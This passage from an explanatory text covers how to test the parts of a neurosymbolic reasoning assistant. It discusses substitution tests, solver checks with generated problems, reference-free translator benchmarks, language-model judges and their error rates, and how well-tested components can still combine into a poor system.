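The faulty translation implies both statements on the first list but wrongly implies two of the four on the other, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. From those two errors, the developer can also tell that a quantifier is at fault. SIV still depends on a correct reference, and it abstains when it can't match the translation's predicates to the reference's.

### Replacing one part with a perfect one

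In a substitution test, the tester replaces one part of the system with a perfect version and runs the same questions again. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes an early version in which people corrected the output of individual components of a photo-captioning program by hand. For Ana's assistant, an expert would supply correct formulas, and a table of fixed sentences would replace the narrator.

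Suppose that the solver makes no mistakes and the tests give these scores:

| Version of the assistant | Right answers |
|---|---|
| as built | 78% |
| correct formulas | 95% |
| fixed wording | 81% |
| correct formulas and fixed wording | 100% |

Correct formulas alone raise the assistant's score from 78% to 95%, so formalization alone caused 17 points of error. Fixed wording alone raises the score to 81%, so narration alone caused 3 points. The assistant originally got 22% of the questions wrong, and the remaining 2 points are questions that need both repairs. The developer should start with the translator because formalization caused most of the errors.

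This derivation assumes that no repair turns a right answer into a wrong one, but fixing only one of two errors that cancel would do so. The same four scores would result if formalization alone caused 18 points of error, narration alone caused 4, and the two errors cancelled on a further 1% of questions. Correcting the formulas would then remove 18 points of error and add 1, for a gain of 17, and correcting the wording would remove 4 and add 1, for a gain of 3. If every question has a yes-or-no answer, this is the only possible explanation, because two errors always cancel. The tester can tell which explanation is right by comparing the versions question by question.

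Measuring the smaller figures accurately also requires a large test. If the assistant answered only 100 questions, "2 points" means two questions, and the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

A substitution that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, tested an agent that invests in a simulated market and contains no language model. One part estimates whether the market is booming, stagnant or in crisis, and the next part generates scenarios from that estimate. Replacing the estimate with the true market state made no detectable difference, although the estimates were poor. The scenario generator discarded most of the information, reproducing only 29% of the true difference in average returns between booms and crises. Only bypassing the generator recovered the lost performance. Alzahrani therefore records such a null result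 as "unresolved" rather than as evidence that the replaced part works.

Ana's assistant could fail in the same way. If the narrator answered from her message instead of the verdict, substituting correct formulas would leave the score at 78%, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the translator worked. The developer could detect the problem by changing the verdict and checking whether the answer changes, as in the causal test.

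The "perfect" part must also actually be perfect. *MoDitector* (2025) applied the test to software for self-driving cars. Perfect output from the perception or prediction module repaired about 89% of the failures traced to that module, while perfect output from the planning or control module repaired 100%. But the "perfect" plan was to brake at once, which avoids most collisions but doesn't get the car to its destination. FOLIO's original formulas pose a similar problem in logic. If a tester used them as the perfect translation, the score could not exceed about 82%, because Z3's results from those formulas disagree with the labels on 18% of the questions.

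Substitution can also help find the source of an error in a single case. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined human-written reasoning steps that a solver had rejected. In 11 cases, correcting the formula made the step pass, so the person's reasoning was acceptable and the error was in the translation. In other cases, the error was in the person's reasoning or in the dataset's own formula for a premise.

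### Testing the core alone

A tester can check a solver without any English by using a program to generate formal problems with known answers. To make a satisfiable problem, the program chooses a solution first and then adds only conditions that the solution meets. Starting from "x is true and y is false", it might add x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y and ¬x ∨ ¬y. All three hold, so the solver must return "sat". Adding ¬x ∨ y produces the contradictory set from Philipp's small certificate, and the solver must now return "unsat". The program can rename the variables and mix the four conditions with thousands of others, because adding conditions never removes a contradiction. For problems whose answer nobody knows, a checker can test the solver's certificate.

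Systems that answer questions about pictures allow a similar test, because the reasoning module works on a list of objects and their properties. In *WINE* (2026), the module returned the expected answer to all 1,024 questions when it received the true properties. When a trained network had to recognize the properties, the module returned the expected answer to 91.70% of the questions, so the errors came from recognition. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) also starts with a module that scores 100% on true inputs, then corrupts some of them. Accuracy falls as the corrupted share grows, although the reasoning rules stay the same.

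For a conventional solver, one wrong verdict reveals a bug that an engineer can find and fix, and certificates can protect users from the bugs that remain. A trained core offers neither fixable bugs nor certificates, so a tester can only estimate how often it fails. If it errs on a share p of problems, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. The estimate covers only problems drawn from the same source as the tests, as SATNet's sharp drop in accuracy on harder Sudoku puzzles showed.

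### Testing the translator without reference formulas

FaithformBench, the test that exposed silent corrections, needs no reference formulas. Cornish and colleagues combine three kinds of failure in one number: the translator produces no valid Lean, turns a correct step into a statement that a prover can refute, or turns an invalid step into one that a prover can prove. Suppose a translator receives 100 correct steps and 100 altered ones. It produces no valid Lean for 10 of the 200, turns 4 correct steps into refutable statements, and turns 30 altered steps into provable ones. If the altered steps are all invalid, at least 44 of the 200 translations, or 22%, are unfaithful.

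The combined score can hide repairs, which are the most important failure in a system meant to find mistakes. Goedel made many repairs but still had the best total of the four specialized translators, so that total is the wrong way to rank translators for such a system.

A low total also doesn't prove that a translator preserves the meaning of the steps. Cornish and colleagues describe a translator that turns every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid step into "0 = 1", which would get a perfect score while discarding everything the steps were about. They therefore recommend the test as one diagnostic among several.

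Test sets can also have faults. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) audited four sets used to test translation into temporal logic, a language for requirements about the order of events, and removed up to 48.43% of the entries. Of the entries removed, 76 (about half) were exact copies of training examples, 60 were ambiguous, and 18 were wrong, trivial or incompatible with the version of the logic they used.

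One ambiguous instruction had the form "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there." It is unclear whether "first" forbids visiting B before A. The reference formula allows it. A system that learns from the training examples can pick up this convention, but a careful reader could not infer it from the sentence. AdaRule, which learns from the examples, scored 78.9% on one of the four sets, compared with 75.8% for NeuroSTAR. With the ambiguous entries removed, NeuroSTAR scored 100% and AdaRule 81.6%. The argument for removing them is sound, but the people who decided which entries were ambiguous had also built NeuroSTAR.

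The remaining entries are still much easier than real rules. Entries in one set based on instructions for robots average 9 words, while the sections of Virginia's driving law that Saha and colleagues also translated average 273. Four language-model translators produced formulas equivalent to each other for 86.7% of the robot instructions but only 25.0% of the driving laws. No reference formulas exist for those laws, so for each law, people were shown one example of behaviour that the final formula forbids. They judged that the law forbade it too in 89 of 106 cases. A wrong formula can pass this check because only one example is tested.

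### Language models as judges

When developers have no reference and no expert, they often ask a language model whether a formula matches the text. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) analyze how such imperfect judges affect a system that keeps revising a formalization until it passes every check.

Let c be the share of problems for which the system returns a correct formalization, and w the share for which it returns a wrong one that passed every check. The developer adds another check, which rejects a share f of the correct results and misses a share m of the wrong ones. Given the same series of drafts, the new share of wrong results, w′, satisfies

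m·w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c·f.

Suppose c is 60%, w is 10%, f is 5% and m is 40%. The new share then lies between 4% and 13%. It is 4% if the only wrong results left are those the check misses (40% of the 10%). It is 13% if every wrong result the check rejects is replaced by another wrong one, and the 3% of problems it sends back despite a correct formalization (5% of the 60%) also end in wrong results that pass. An extra check is therefore guaranteed to do no harm only if it never rejects a correct formalization. In practice, the check also changes the feedback and therefore the drafts, and the theorem does not cover this effect.

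This kind of damage occurred on e-SNLI, a set of everyday sentences with explanations. In a hand-checked sample, 24% of the problems started with a correct draft that some check rejected. Revision corrected 16% of the problems and spoiled 8%.

Xu and colleagues also compared their judges with human annotators. One judge, which used GPT-5.4-mini, decided whether each formal statement matched its source sentence. It missed 9.8% of the unfaithful statements in miniF2F, a set of mostly competition mathematics, but 73.3% of those in ProofNet, which contains university mathematics. It still agreed with people on 90.5% of the ProofNet statements, but a judge that approved everything would have agreed on about 88%, since these rates imply that about 12% of the statements were unfaithful. They also imply that the judge flagged only about 4% of the statements.

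In *ProofPatch* (2026), the judge raised many false alarms on advanced material. It was right about 84.5% of all statements, but only 40 of the 78 graduate-level statements it flagged as unfaithful actually were. Evidence checked by Lean's kernel, such as a proof that a statement is false, counted against only eight graduate-level statements, seven of which were unfaithful. Adding this evidence to the judge's prompt did not improve its accuracy. Using the evidence to override the judge changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better.

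A developer should measure a judge's misses and false alarms on statements like those the system will handle, because neither overall agreement nor results on easier material predict these error rates. A judge can still save people work. When Brunello and colleagues had a language model choose which FOLIO entries to review, reviewers could bring the set to 90% accuracy by checking fewer than 20% of the entries, compared with more than 76% without the model's guidance.

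### Why good parts can make a bad system

Even if every part of Ana's assistant passes its own tests, the assembled system can do worse than those scores suggest, because each part receives inputs from the others that its tests didn't include. The narrator may have been tested on short formulas with clear predicate names and then have to explain a page of formulas whose names the translator invented. The solver may have handled every generated problem within a second and then time out on a clumsy but correct formula.

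Improving one part may also fail to help the rest. Alzahrani repaired the scenario generator so that it no longer understated the difference between booms and crises, but investment results did not detectably improve, partly because the generator now exaggerated the difference. *MoDitector* similarly reports that perfect perception doesn't ensure safe decisions in the modules after it.

Artificial errors are often easier to detect than real ones. SIV scored the reference formula above a deliberately damaged one in over 99% of pairs. On 434 translations written by language models and checked by experts, it had about an 84% chance of scoring a correct translation above a faulty one. If a translator is wrong on 10% of questions, a check that catches 80% of planted errors would be expected to leave wrong formulas on 2% of questions. If it catches only 30% of the translator's own errors, it leaves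 wrong formulas on 7%.

Separate components can also make the same errors. In Xu and colleagues' system, a judge that looked for missing claims caught only 8% of the unfaithful results that the statement judge had missed. Similarly, the translator and the narrator could both misread "month of service" in the same way.

Testing only the whole system can miss a faulty part. When Alzahrani disabled the check that was supposed to reject bad scenarios, the agent's results did not visibly change. A developer needs to run the assembled assistant on real messages and save the formula, the verdict and the answer for each one. An expert can then examine a random sample of both right and wrong answers. The right answers need checking because a faulty rule can give one employee the correct answer and the next employee a wrong one.
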